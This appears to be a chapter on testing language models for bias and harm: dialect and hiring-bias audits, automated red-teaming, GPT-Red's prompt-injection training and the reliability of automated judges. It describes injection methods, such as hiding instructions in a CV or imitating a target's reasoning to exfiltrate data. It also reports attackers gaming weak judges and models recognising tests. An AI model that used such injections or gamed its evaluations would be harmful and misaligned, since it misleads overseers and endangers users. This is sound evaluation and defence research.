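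Li and colleagues then built a fixed benchmark of 55,204 picture-and-question pairs. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each answered 91% correctly, Gemini 3 Pro Preview 79%, and Llama 3.2 11B 13%. The researchers checked 1,500 of the questions by hand and found that about 5% were faulty, which may explain part of the 9% that the best models got wrong.

DeepBias measures unfounded judgments about people, not gaps between groups. A model that called every person in the pictures a criminal would score zero, even though it treated everyone alike. To find unequal treatment, a tester would have to compare how often the model says yes across the matched pictures.

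### Prejudice against dialects

Sociolinguists have long tested attitudes to dialect by playing recordings in different dialects and asking listeners to describe the speakers. In 2024, Hofmann and colleagues adapted this method for language models by giving them tweets in African American English and Standard American English and measuring which adjectives the models were likely to apply to the writer. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models were more likely to link African American English with words such as "dirty" and "lazy".

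When prompts mentioned race outright, the same models described African Americans more favourably. Haq and Saldías note that the contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-4. The training had apparently improved the models' descriptions of Black people without removing the bias against a dialect that many Black people speak.

Between January and March 2026, Törnberg tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, for hiring bias by name and by dialect. All 19 were more likely to call a person hireable under a Black name than under a white one, by an average of 3 percentage points. But all 19 were less likely to call the writer of a short self-introduction hireable when it was in African American English than when the same content was in Standard American English, by an average of 30 points.

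Törnberg suggests that developers have corrected the bias that auditors usually look for but not the less visible one. This is plausible, but a dialect changes far more of the text than a name does, and models might also penalise a white applicant who writes informally. Törnberg's 15 pairs of introductions can't separate the effect of dialect from that of informality. Adding a third version in informal Standard American English would help to do so.

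Models can show more dialect bias when they compare people directly. Kondapally and colleagues had three models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The rating gaps between dialects were larger when a model saw both tweets together than when it rated them separately. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants' cover letters may therefore get more biased results than a test on single letters would show.

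### Hiring tests on newer models

Recent results are much better when the prompts differ by name. Gao and colleagues gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job postings and asked whether to invite each applicant to a phone interview. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, favoured white names by 2.1 points. Nine of the 13 later models favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those results are not statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction. The other four, including GPT-5.4 mini, had no clear gap. Most of the later models also favoured women. The study included only one model from 2023, so it is better evidence about recent models than about when or why the direction changed.

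In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on hiring, lending and emergency medicine. None of the 36 comparisons between names that they planned in advance was significant after correction. For yes-or-no hiring decisions, the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, and the interval excluded gaps much above half a point.

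Vohra and Ravikiran's results are good evidence that these models don't react strongly to names in simple hiring prompts. The results don't cover dialect, and they may not hold for realistic prompts like those Karvonen and Marks used.

Models may also recognise the test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked for a ranking of four applications that were identical except for the names, the models always declared a tie. When later shown such requests and asked their purpose, the models mentioned fairness or bias 89% of the time. A test that always ends in a tie can't reveal a bias, but the ties don't prove that the models were hiding a preference, since they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby.

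So the researchers disguised the comparison. They gave the four names to applications of different quality, and rotated them so that each race appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each place on the list. Only 2% of the models' answers then mentioned fairness. Being listed first raised an applicant's rank by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any effect of race they measured. A tester who always listed white applicants first could mistake this advantage for racial bias.

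### When equal treatment is the wrong standard

Sometimes the right answer depends on the person's group. If a 30-year-old woman has abdominal pain, a doctor should consider pregnancy, and a test that required the same advice for a man would count a correct answer as biased. Tonneau and colleagues avoid this problem by using only questions whose answers should not depend on race or gender. This makes any difference between answers easy to interpret, but it leaves out the cases where getting the difference right matters most.

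For those cases, an expert can write what a good answer to each version should contain. The tester then checks each answer against the standard for its version and compares the failure rates. The company should test the invented assistant this way too. The assistant should tell an applicant who says she is deaf that she can ask for captions in a video interview, but its assessment of her skills should be the same as for a hearing applicant. The company can score the two parts separately.

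Another objection is that measures of fairness conflict. Suppose a screening tool assesses 100 applicants from each of two groups for a job that requires a forklift licence. In one group 60 have the licence, and in the other 40 do. The tool makes mistakes at the same rate in both groups, recommending 80% of those with a licence and 20% of those without.

| | Group with 60 licences | Group with 40 licences |
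| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommended with a licence | 48 | 32 |
| Recommended without a licence | 8 | 12 |
| Total recommended | 56 | 44 |
| Share of recommendations that are correct | 86% | 73% |

The error rates are equal for both groups, but the tool recommends fewer people from the second group, and its recommendations there are less reliable. The company could equalise the totals only by treating people with the same qualifications differently. As long as the groups differ in how many people hold a licence, no useful tool can equalise the error rates, the totals and the reliability at once.

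A matched test avoids this conflict because both versions of a file have the same qualifications. It measures only whether the group cue changed the decision, so the result is clear but narrow. If the assistant marks down everyone with an employment gap, it marks down both versions equally and the test shows no difference, even if most of the real applicants with gaps are mothers. To find that problem, the company has to compare results for its real applicants, which can show how many mothers are affected. It also has to decide whether an employment gap matters for the job, because statistics can't show whether the criterion is fair.

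People also disagree about whether favouring Black or female applicants is a flaw in a model. Some would defend the preference as a counterweight to discrimination by human recruiters, but Gao and colleagues argue that a screener should favour neither side. Their position is easier to defend for an individual reference, because the assistant can't know what discrimination that applicant has faced. A company that wants a counterweight should write it into its policy, where lawyers and applicants can challenge it, instead of accepting whatever preference the model has.

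## Probing by machine

The tester with the 61-year-old forklift driver needs about ten minutes for one conversation, and a language model can write hundreds of similar requests in that time.

Automated red-teaming runs as a loop. An attacker model writes a test input, and the target, the model under test, answers it. A judge scores the answer, and the software uses the score to choose or improve the next inputs. For the invented assistant, the attacker might write a manager's request for a reference. The judge could be another language model that uses the company's rule against stereotyping to score each reference from 0 to 1.

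In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) ran this loop at DeepMind against a now outdated chatbot. They used a one-line prompt to have the attacker list questions to ask someone, and collected half a million. Their classifier judged 18,444 of the chatbot's replies (3.7%) offensive. Some of these failures suggested a remedy. For example, the researchers found that a joke about dyslexic people appeared 546 times in the chatbot's training text, from which it could be removed.

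### Why an attacker repeats itself

Perez and colleagues then trained the attacker by reinforcement learning, with the judge's score as its reward. At the most aggressive setting, over 40% of its questions drew an offensive reply. But 78% of those questions contained the word "invisible", because the chatbot answered badly when asked what it would do if nobody could see it, and training rewarded the attacker for asking such questions.

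The cause is the objective. If an attacker uses trick i with probability pᵢ, and that trick earns an average score of Rᵢ, its expected score is

Σ pᵢRᵢ

This sum is largest when all the probability goes to the highest-scoring trick, however small its lead. Suppose mentioning new technology makes the invented assistant stereotype an older applicant 40% of the time, and asking for a shorter reference does so 30% of the time. A fully trained attacker would always mention new technology, so the company would get hundreds of examples of one fault and none of the other.

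The usual remedy is to reward variety as well:

maximise E[R(x, y) + λN(x)]

Here x is the attacker's prompt, y is the target's answer, R is the judge's score, N measures how much the prompt differs from earlier ones, λ is the weight given to N, and E is the average over many attempts.

To see the effect, let N be minus the share of earlier attempts that used the same trick, and let λ be 0.5. The technology trick becomes less valuable each time the attacker repeats it. If p is its share of the attempts, the attacker settles where both tricks are worth the same:

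0.40 − 0.5p = 0.30 − 0.5(1 − p)

This gives p = 0.6. The overall success rate drops from 40% to 36%, but the company learns about both faults.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, measured a prompt's novelty by how many word sequences it shared with earlier prompts and how close it was to them in meaning. They also penalized drift from ordinary language and rewarded randomness. Randomness alone was not enough, since an attacker can choose at random from a few dissimilar prompts and still miss all the others. With the novelty reward, the attacker wrote more varied prompts and was at least as effective.

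In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI noticed that an attacker could cover many topics while using only a few tactics. So they first had a language model write a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for the judge. The attacker then made several attempts at each goal and received a higher reward for an attack whose style differed from its previous ones.

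*Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) trains its attacker to produce each prompt with a probability proportional to the prompt's score, rather than to maximise the score, so the two tricks above would get about 57% and 43% of the attempts. Keeping attacks varied remains an open problem, especially when attacker and target learn at the same time. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) cites one such study that reported varied attacks and another in which the variety shrank.

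### Goals in plain language

Most of these attackers learned to elicit outputs that a single content-safety classifier would flag. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) set out to train an attacker that could pursue a new goal described in one sentence of plain English, without a ready-made judge for that goal.

In this method, a large model takes the goal and writes specific examples of it, ways to disguise the request, and five yes-or-no questions for the judge. The attacker, a much smaller model (Qwen3-8B), receives the goal with one example and one disguise and writes a prompt. Its reward is 1 if the judge finds that the target did what the goal describes, 0 if the attack fails, and −0.2 if the attacker's output isn't in the required format.

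The researchers trained the attacking model on 15 goals, most of them kinds of offensive text such as insults, ethnic slurs, bullying and attacks on a person's identity. Training raised its success rate on these goals from 34% to 85%. On goals kept out of training, the rate rose only from 21% to 29%, although a version trained against a different target reached 38%. The results for the two sets of goals aren't directly comparable, because a language model judged success on the first set, while simple programs that look for fixed patterns judged it on the second.

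The held-out goals were all technical, such as writing malware or importing software packages that don't exist, so the experiment didn't test whether the attacker could take on a new ethical goal, such as getting the invented assistant to patronise older applicants. None of the 15 training goals involved unequal treatment either. In each case, a judge could recognise success from a single response.

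In an earlier trial by the same researchers, the attacker exploited a weak judge. The program meant to detect malware only checked whether the response contained code, so the attacker learned to ask vaguely for a script for security purposes, which usually produced some code and earned the reward. The researchers rarely saw this once they used several goals and more detailed judging questions. Adding a reward for variety improved the attacker in one configuration but ruined its training in another.

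### GPT-Red

In July 2026 OpenAI announced a far larger attacker, which it keeps for internal use. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) calls the attacker's training the largest documented safety run. The attacker is mainly meant to find prompt injections, such as instructions hidden in a CV, which are a security problem. Jailbreaks that draw out forbidden content were a smaller part of its training.

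GPT-Red began as a copy of GPT-5.5 and was trained against a group of defender models that were learning too. In each round, the software picks a task for the defender, such as answering a question from a set of files, and one place where GPT-Red may insert text, such as an email or a search result. It also gives GPT-Red a goal, such as making the defender send private data to an outside address. GPT-Red tests drafts on the defender, reads the results and submits a final version. The software inserts this version, and the defender continues.

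Usually, the attacker is rewarded for reaching its goal, while the defender is rewarded only if it resists the attack and also finishes its original task. A defender that refuses everything therefore earns nothing. Automatic checks give a score of zero to attacks that break the rules, for instance by changing text that a real intruder couldn't reach. In the jailbreak rounds, the attacker's text must look like a plausible conversation, and it can't supply the forbidden content itself and merely ask for a translation.

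In early runs with only one defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tricks. The researchers got more varied attacks by adding defenders with different weaknesses, because an attack that worked on one often failed against another.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑Red* (2026), compares GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from an earlier public contest. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for the humans. Some of this advantage comes from testing drafts on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it had to write a single attack without testing it, and much better when it could test drafts. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) cautions more generally that open contests attract many beginners, so an average over all entrants understates what skilled people can do.

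OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, its newest model at the time. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, which arrive in the user's own message. It was less resistant in tests that hid the instructions in material such as web pages. For one of these, Wallace and colleagues trained on the weaker half of a set of attacks and held out the stronger half. Across the held-out attacks and unfamiliar settings, the model resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. OpenAI also checked for over-refusal and reports that the model's normal abilities did not suffer.

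Bias does not seem to have been among GPT-Red's goals. Wallace and colleagues name self-harm, illicit advice, and biological, chemical and cyber risks as jailbreak topics, but not bias. They plan to add more training on jailbreaks, but don't mention bias there either.

### Why bias is harder to search for

A program can check most of GPT-Red's goals, for example by detecting whether the defender sent the private data. This gives the attacker a dependable signal over a very large number of attempts.

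Stereotyping is much harder to score. Even the trained annotators in Weidinger and colleagues' study often disagreed about it, and automated judges make mistakes too. An attacker trained on a judge's scores also learns the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flags any mention of age, the attacker will fill the report with harmless references that mention it. If the judge doesn't flag a reference that calls a 61-year-old "surprisingly" open to new technology, the attacker gets no reward for eliciting that phrase and stops looking for others like it. The company might then conclude that its assistant doesn't stereotype older people.

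The scoring scale also affects which outputs the attacker looks for. For jailbreaks, GPT-Red's judge scores how close a response comes to the most harmful answer possible. A similar scale for bias would push the attacker towards eliciting open insults. But the invented assistant is more likely to harm applicants with faint praise, which would score low.

Searching for unequal treatment also makes the danger of testing many groups much worse. Suppose an attacker is rewarded for the gap between two groups on matched prompts, and it tries 1,000 kinds of request with 20 pairs of applicants for each. Even if the assistant is perfectly fair and recommends applicants from either group with 80% probability, chance alone would produce a gap of around 40 percentage points in the worst-looking case, and the attacker would pick that case.

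Machines can still search for bias when the right answer is clear. The DeepBias researchers trained a model to write questions for which "cannot determine" was the only correct reply, so the judge had little to interpret. Perez and colleagues tried a more open search in 2022. Their attacker model generated 10,000 group names and 100,000 question templates, and they compared how often the chatbot was offensive about each group. It was more offensive about white men than about Jains, for example, which they attributed to its standing instructions. But the list of groups also included gnomes and people who like brunch. The researchers recommended using the method only to find possible biases for people to review, which is still good advice where the judgment is contested.

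### Machines and people compared

The clearest figures on cost come from security testing. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) reports that two versions of an AI agent cost $18 and $59 an hour to run. The average American penetration tester earns about $125,000 a year, or $60 an hour. The cheaper agent found about as many vulnerabilities as the more expensive one. But the agents tended to report a flaw and move on when the best human testers would have investigated further, and once missed a more serious flaw on the same system.

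These savings would be smaller in ethics work, because someone has to read the results. At one minute each, checking the 18,444 failures that Perez and colleagues found would take more than 300 of the 400 hours the invented company's team has. A thorough automated search can also require a lot of computing. Before releasing GPT-5.6, OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to look for jailbreaks that work on many requests, and it still brought in expert human testers.

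Machine and human testers each find problems the other misses. Perez and colleagues listed the 100 phrases most closely linked with offensive replies, and 37 of them were absent from an earlier collection of conversations by paid human testers. Without any training to provoke, only 2.3% of the machine's questions were themselves offensive, compared with 36% of those people had written. This is an advantage when looking for accidental harm, since most managers who ask for a reference are polite. It's also a reason for an ethics team to begin with an untrained attacker, since training it to succeed makes it less like an ordinary user.

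People are better than automated methods at finding stereotypes that depend on context or local culture, according to earlier research that Kim and colleagues cite. *Anecdoctoring* (2025) points out that most red-teaming happens in English, and that translating English prompts is not enough to test for disinformation. It instead generates prompts from real fact-checks, which can reflect local concerns and current news. A company could try something similar for bias by giving the automated attacker real complaints from each country.

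An early version of GPT-Red discovered a new type of injection, which imitates the target's own reasoning so that the target treats it as its own. Another research group found the same attack independently. It worked on GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time. The method was new, but OpenAI had chosen the goal. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that people may think of scenarios or whole classes of attack that GPT-Red missed. In ethics work, the new discovery is often the harm itself, such as the gossiping parent that the South Korean tutor thought of. Microsoft's own tool can write prompts, run attacks and score responses, but Bullwinkel and colleagues say people are still needed to define new categories of harm.

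Many practitioners were still wary of automated tools in 2025. *Organization Matters* (2025) reports interviews with 15 red-teamers, 11 of whom had high hopes for automation but didn't rely on the available tools. The paper predates GPT-Red, so opinions may have changed since.

### What people still decide

Even a fully automated exercise depends on the person who writes its instructions. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested how much in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They had a model rewrite each set of instructions from five real exercises with human testers, covering three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. They then gave all 45 versions to the same attacker, which made 22,500 attacks on five models.

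Attacks succeeded 22% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14% when they didn't. They succeeded 15% of the time when the instructions defined harm and 19% when they didn't. These comparisons are weak evidence, because the five original sets of instructions also differed in other ways. The evidence on level of detail is better, because the researchers varied it deliberately. For psychological harm, the success rate was 21% when the instructions named only the broad category, 16% when they named a narrower type, and 23% when they added a specific case.

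A low success rate may reflect the instructions as much as the model. The invented company should try several versions of the instructions and publish them with its results. It could also give the attacker examples of stereotyping and give the full definition only to the judge, although nobody has tested this.

### Dividing the work

The company's testers should start by exploring the assistant themselves, with help from the job applicants they have hired. When one of them finds a failure, such as the word "surprisingly" in the forklift driver's reference, a model can write several hundred variations on the request, changing the job, the applicant's age and the manager's wording while keeping the tone of an ordinary request. This would show whether the assistant makes the same mistake about, for example, a 58-year-old nurse. Testers wouldn't have time to check every job themselves. The same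 model can fill in the applicant files for matched tests.

An automated judge can then flag harmful responses, but people should read the flagged responses and a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, the company would find the judge's false alarms but not the harmful responses it missed. If people find no harm in a sample of 100, probably fewer than 3% of the responses the judge passed are harmful.

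People should handle some conversations from start to finish. A machine can play an applicant who has been rejected forty times, but deciding whether the assistant treated him well takes someone who understands distress. Microsoft's team is writing guidelines for such tests with specialists in psychology, sociology and medicine. The lawyer and the applicants should also settle any disagreement between the judge and a tester about the rule.

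Automation spares testers from writing abuse, but they still have to read it. Feffer and colleagues found accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they reviewed their attacker's results. A machine can produce such material faster than anyone can safely read it, so the company should run only as many attacks as the daily limit on distressing material allows.

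## Judging outputs and measuring failure rates

In a hypothetical case, a manager asks an AI assistant for a respectable reason to turn down a pregnant applicant. The assistant replies that it can't help with discrimination, then drafts a letter that blames a change in the company's needs. A judge that looks for a refusal would pass this reply, but judges that check whether the manager got what he wanted or whether the letter could harm the applicant would count it as a failure.

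### What each kind of judge checks

The simplest automatic judge is a list of refusal phrases. If a response contains none of them, the program counts the attack as a success. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) tested a list of 37 phrases, including "Sorry", "never" and "is not". With this list, the program would count an insulting response containing the word "never" as a refusal. In one of the paper's examples, a model asked for fake news wrote a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and pointed out that it was false. This method counts the response as a successful attack because the model didn't refuse.

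A classifier can recognise only the kinds of harm it was built for. OpenAI's moderation tool has no category for misinformation, and in this test it was given only the response, not the request. Wan and colleagues also tried a classifier for toxic language on 1,040 responses, 48 of which a human annotator had labelled harmful. It flagged three responses but none of the 48, because most of the harmful ones gave dangerous instructions in polite words. The classifier would probably also miss a polite reference letter that stereotypes an applicant.

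A language model can judge outputs by the company's own written rule if the rule is in its prompt. Judging prompts in published papers range from a single line asking for a 1-to-5 harm score to long lists of rules. People can weigh context better, but they are slow and can judge only what they know about. Wan and colleagues' annotator found that someone who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept a made-up claim about an unfamiliar country.

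A model can also appear to comply without producing anything harmful. One model agreed to explain how to make a bomb but gave a recipe for sauce, which the annotator counted as a failed attack. For severe requests, such as weapons or hacking, real steps towards the goal counted as harmful even if they wouldn't work. For fake news, the text had to be capable of causing harm, so obvious jokes didn't count.

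For most of the invented assistant's work, the company needs a judge that applies its rule against stereotyping to the text itself. It also needs matched prompts to detect biases that can't be seen in a single text. Checking whether the assistant refused or complied would be misleading, because it should comply when a manager asks for a reference, and a list of refusal phrases would count every normal reference as a successful attack.

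### Eight judges on the same outputs

Wan and colleagues reviewed 76 academic papers on red-teaming language models, 66 of which reported an attack success rate. Only five developed their own definition of harm. Another 23 gave no definition, 23 took one from earlier work, and 18 left it to the judging model, with some overlap between these last groups. Most of the papers therefore relied on someone else's dataset, classifier or prompt to define "success".

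To see how much this matters, the researchers sent 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a popular dataset, to both Llama 2 and Llama 3. They added computer-generated text designed to stop the models refusing. One researcher labelled all 1,040 responses under a rule fixed beforehand, without seeing any automatic verdicts. Eight automatic judges, including four versions of GPT-4o with different prompts, then assessed the same responses.

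| Judge | Success rate, Llama 2 | Success rate, Llama 3 | Kappa | Harmful responses missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% | | | |
| Refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% | 0.69 | 7 | 27 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6.7% | 5.8% | 0.79 | 3 | 20 |
| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% | 0.65 | 21 | 6 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% | 0.21 | 35 | 45 |
| GPT-4o, score of 1–5, no criteria | 4.6% | 4.6% | 0.65 | 16 | 16 |
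| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.4% | 5.2% | 0.76 | 10 | 12 |
| GPT-4o, scores of 0–10, with criteria | 6.3% | 6.2% | 0.71 | 7 | 24 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.4% | 4.6% | 0.81 | 9 | 8 |

Cohen's kappa, like the alpha that Weidinger and colleagues used, compares raters' agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. OpenAI Moderation agreed with the annotator on 960 of the 1,040 responses, or 92.3%. But the annotator labelled only 48 responses harmful and the tool flagged 58. If both had picked that many at random, they would still have agreed about 90.3% of the time, so

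κ = (0.923 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903) ≈ 0.21

Accuracy is a poor measure of a judge when failures are rare. A judge that passed every response would have agreed with the annotator 95% of the time, but its kappa would have been zero.

All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 responses, nearly all of them harmless. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that the annotator had labelled harmful.

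Two of the judges ranked the models in opposite order. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer than Llama 2, largely because it missed 14 of Llama 3's harmful answers to requests for misinformation. OpenAI Moderation made Llama 3 look more dangerous because it wrongly flagged 34 of that model's responses, most of them refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The annotator found no clear difference. Only the gap measured by OpenAI Moderation remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Still, a researcher who used just one judge might not have noticed anything wrong.

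The measured success rate also depends on the cutoff for counting a response as harmful. Wan and colleagues counted scores of 3 or more on the five-point scale and got a success rate of 4.6%. Counting only the maximum score, as some papers do, gave 1.3% for the same responses and judge.

Large differences were much more robust. A second attack, which edits a model's internals to stop it from refusing, beat the first by 58 to 91 percentage points, depending on the judge and model.

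The study is limited to two models from 2023 and 2024 and to openly harmful requests in English. A kappa of 0.81 means close agreement with one person, whose labels another annotator might dispute. The judge that did best in the study may not be the best at recognising faint praise in a job reference, so the invented company would have to test its judges on its own texts.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested judges on harder cases. People labelled 6,642 responses that an automatic judge had flagged as harmful, all from attacks on four open models. They agreed in only 1,437 cases, or 22%. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four other automatic judges did little better than guessing. The sample left out everything the first judge had passed, including most of the obvious refusals, so the error rate of nearly half doesn't apply to responses in general.

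Using several judges didn't prevent errors, since they sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Judges' mistakes also inflated the measured success rates of some attacks. One attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, which gives a judge many chances to wrongly count an attempt as successful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate of all the attacks before the researchers corrected for these false positives and the lowest afterwards.

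### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an attack success rate as an estimate, like a survival rate in a medical trial. The quantity it estimates depends on three choices:

- the success criteria, meaning exactly which responses count as failures
- the distribution of goals, meaning which harmful results the tester tries to get and how often each one comes up
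- the conditions, such as the model's settings and what the attacker knows and can do

The tester also has to decide how to combine several tries at the same goal. For the invented company, a complete description of the failure rate might be "the share of references that break our rule against stereotyping, for the mix of requests managers normally send, using the launch version at its usual temperature, with one try per request".

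Comparing two rates requires what Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, meaning that the two quantities would be worth comparing even if the tester knew both exactly. A trial that compared two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one would fail this test, however many patients took part. A 2023 paper on jailbreaks had a similar problem. It reported success rates of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival, but its own method got 392 responses to each request and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, while the rival method got a single response.

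Comparing failure rates across kinds of harm can also be incoherent when the prompts differ in difficulty. If testers write easy prompts about adult content and difficult ones about hate speech, the rates partly reflect that difference. One solution is to draw both sets of prompts from real requests, so that the rates at least describe how often each failure occurs in use.

The other requirement is measurement validity, which means each rate has to measure what it is supposed to. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts that an earlier study had used to test whether models broke OpenAI's rules on political activity. They found that complying would be a clear violation for one prompt, borderline for seven, and clearly acceptable for two. Many of the prompts asked whether the model could do something forbidden rather than asking it to do so. A high success rate on such prompts is poor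 evidence that a model is unsafe.

A valid comparison sometimes requires different procedures in different settings. To compare toxic speech in English and French in Canada, for example, a tester needs one definition of toxic speech but different prompts and judges for each language.

### One try or fifty

Take a request that leads the invented assistant to stereotype the applicant 2% of the time. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least one failure in 50 is

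1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

A manager who asks once has a 2% chance of getting a bad reference, and a tester who asks 50 times has a 64% chance of finding at least one. The company could truthfully publish either figure, and would mislead readers only if it compared its 2% with a competitor's 64%.

Repeating a harmful request can work as well as an elaborate jailbreak. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to Llama 2, 50 times each, at a high temperature and without any jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, the judge counted at least one response as harmful. In an earlier study, the rate was 31% for the same model and requests with one try each. Most of the jailbreaks in that study succeeded on fewer than 60% of requests, even with about 50 tries. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges, but researchers who announce a new attack should show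 that it works better than repeating the original request 50 times.

The failure rate on single tries and the share of requests that fail at least once over many tries can also change independently. For example, two assistants tested on the same 100 requests could both fail on 2% of single tries. If one has a 2% chance of failing on every request, then after 50 tries per request it will have failed at least once on about 64 of them. If the other always fails on two requests and never on the other 98, it will have failed on only those two. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a similar effect when they raised the temperature. Except at the highest temperatures, the single-try rate stayed at about 20%, but the share of requests that failed at least once in 49 tries rose because more requests had a small chance of failing.

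For an ethics team, the failure rate for single tries is usually the better guide to how many people the assistant will harm, because most managers ask it for a reference only once. The failure rate for many tries matters more when someone wants a harmful answer and will keep asking.

### Three hundred tries without a failure

If the assistant has no failures in 300 tries, its failure rate p could still be close to 1%, because the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)³⁰⁰, falls to 5% only when p reaches about 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of tries gives a quick estimate of this limit.

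An assistant that writes 10,000 references a year would produce 100 bad ones at a failure rate of 1%. The company would need about 3,000 tries without a failure to bring the upper limit on that rate down to 0.1%.

This upper limit on the failure rate applies only to the kind of request the company tried, and it is higher when the judge misses some failures. If the judge catches only 90% of failures, 300 tries without a flag are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 1.1%.

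A failure rate based on only a few failures is also uncertain. Six failures in 300 tries is 2%, but the 95% interval from Wilson's method, which suits low rates, runs from about 0.9% to 4.3%. If a new version of the assistant failed three times in 300 tries, the company couldn't tell whether the assistant had improved or the drop was due to chance.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose the company uses a language model to judge 10,000 references, 2% of which break the rule. The model catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 3% of the rest.

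| | Flagged | Passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 200 bad references | 180 | 20 |
| 9,800 good references | 294 | 9,506 |

The judge flags 474 references, so the company would report a failure rate of 4.7%, more than twice the true rate. About 62% of the flags are false because there are 49 times as many good references as bad ones, even though the judge makes mistakes on a much smaller share of the good ones.

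An automatic judge that is usually right can still greatly overstate a low failure rate. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on making audio models safer, compared an automatic judge with human labels on 500 responses. The judge was right 91% of the time. It missed only three of the 186 unsafe responses but flagged 43 of the 314 safe ones, apparently because of their topic. If only 2% of responses were unsafe and the judge made mistakes at the same rates, it would flag about 15% as unsafe.

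A company that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

With the figures above, this gives (0.0474 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03) = 0.02, the true 2%.

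To estimate the judge's error rates, people have to label a sample of both good and bad references. When failures are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate. If people check 100 good references and the judge flagged three, its false-alarm rate could easily be 4.7% instead of 3%. In that case every flag might be false, and the true failure rate could be zero. Lee and colleagues' method would give the estimate of 2% a margin of about 3.8 points either way. Checking 1,000 good references and 100 bad ones shrinks the margin to about 1.3 points. The company should therefore spend much of its checking time on references that turn out to be fine.

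The correction also assumes that the judge makes mistakes at the same rates in the sample and in the real test. Those rates can vary between models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both fail half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The judge reports a failure rate of 46% for the first model and 60% for the second, because it misses more failures on the first and raises more false alarms on the second.

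A biased judge can make an assistant look biased in the same way. If 2% of references break the rule for both men and women, but the judge wrongly flags 3% of good references for men and 6% for women, the measured rates will be 4.7% and 7.7%. The company should measure the judge's errors separately for each group before concluding that such a gap is real.

### When annotators disagree

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct, but annotators disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three causes. Annotators may misunderstand the task and need better training. The rule may be ambiguous and need rewriting. Or annotators may have different values, in which case the company has to decide how much weight to give each view.

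The researchers looked for these causes in DICES, a set of 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. For each annotator, they fitted a few simple rules that predicted the person's ratings from the conversation's content. Some annotators mistakenly called a conversation unsafe whenever the user wrote something harmful, although the task was to rate only the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of contradicting a harmful remark. The experts who set the official labels considered changing the subject safe, but the instructions were unclear on this point.

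Groups of annotators also differed. When a response seemed to recommend tea for a cough, annotators with a college degree judged it unsafe, while those with a high-school education or less judged it safe. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that education caused the difference, and they warn against using such patterns to predict an individual's views.

One way to check for carelessness is to ask annotators which words led to their decision. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts that three people each labelled hateful, offensive or normal. In the part they used for testing, 43% of the disagreements were between "hateful" and "offensive", with nobody choosing "normal". Among pairs of annotators who chose different labels in these cases, 73% had highlighted largely the same words, and some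 exactly the same ones. This suggests that they read the post the same way but disagreed about when an offensive post becomes hateful. The overlap doesn't rule out error, since people can notice the right words and still misunderstand them.

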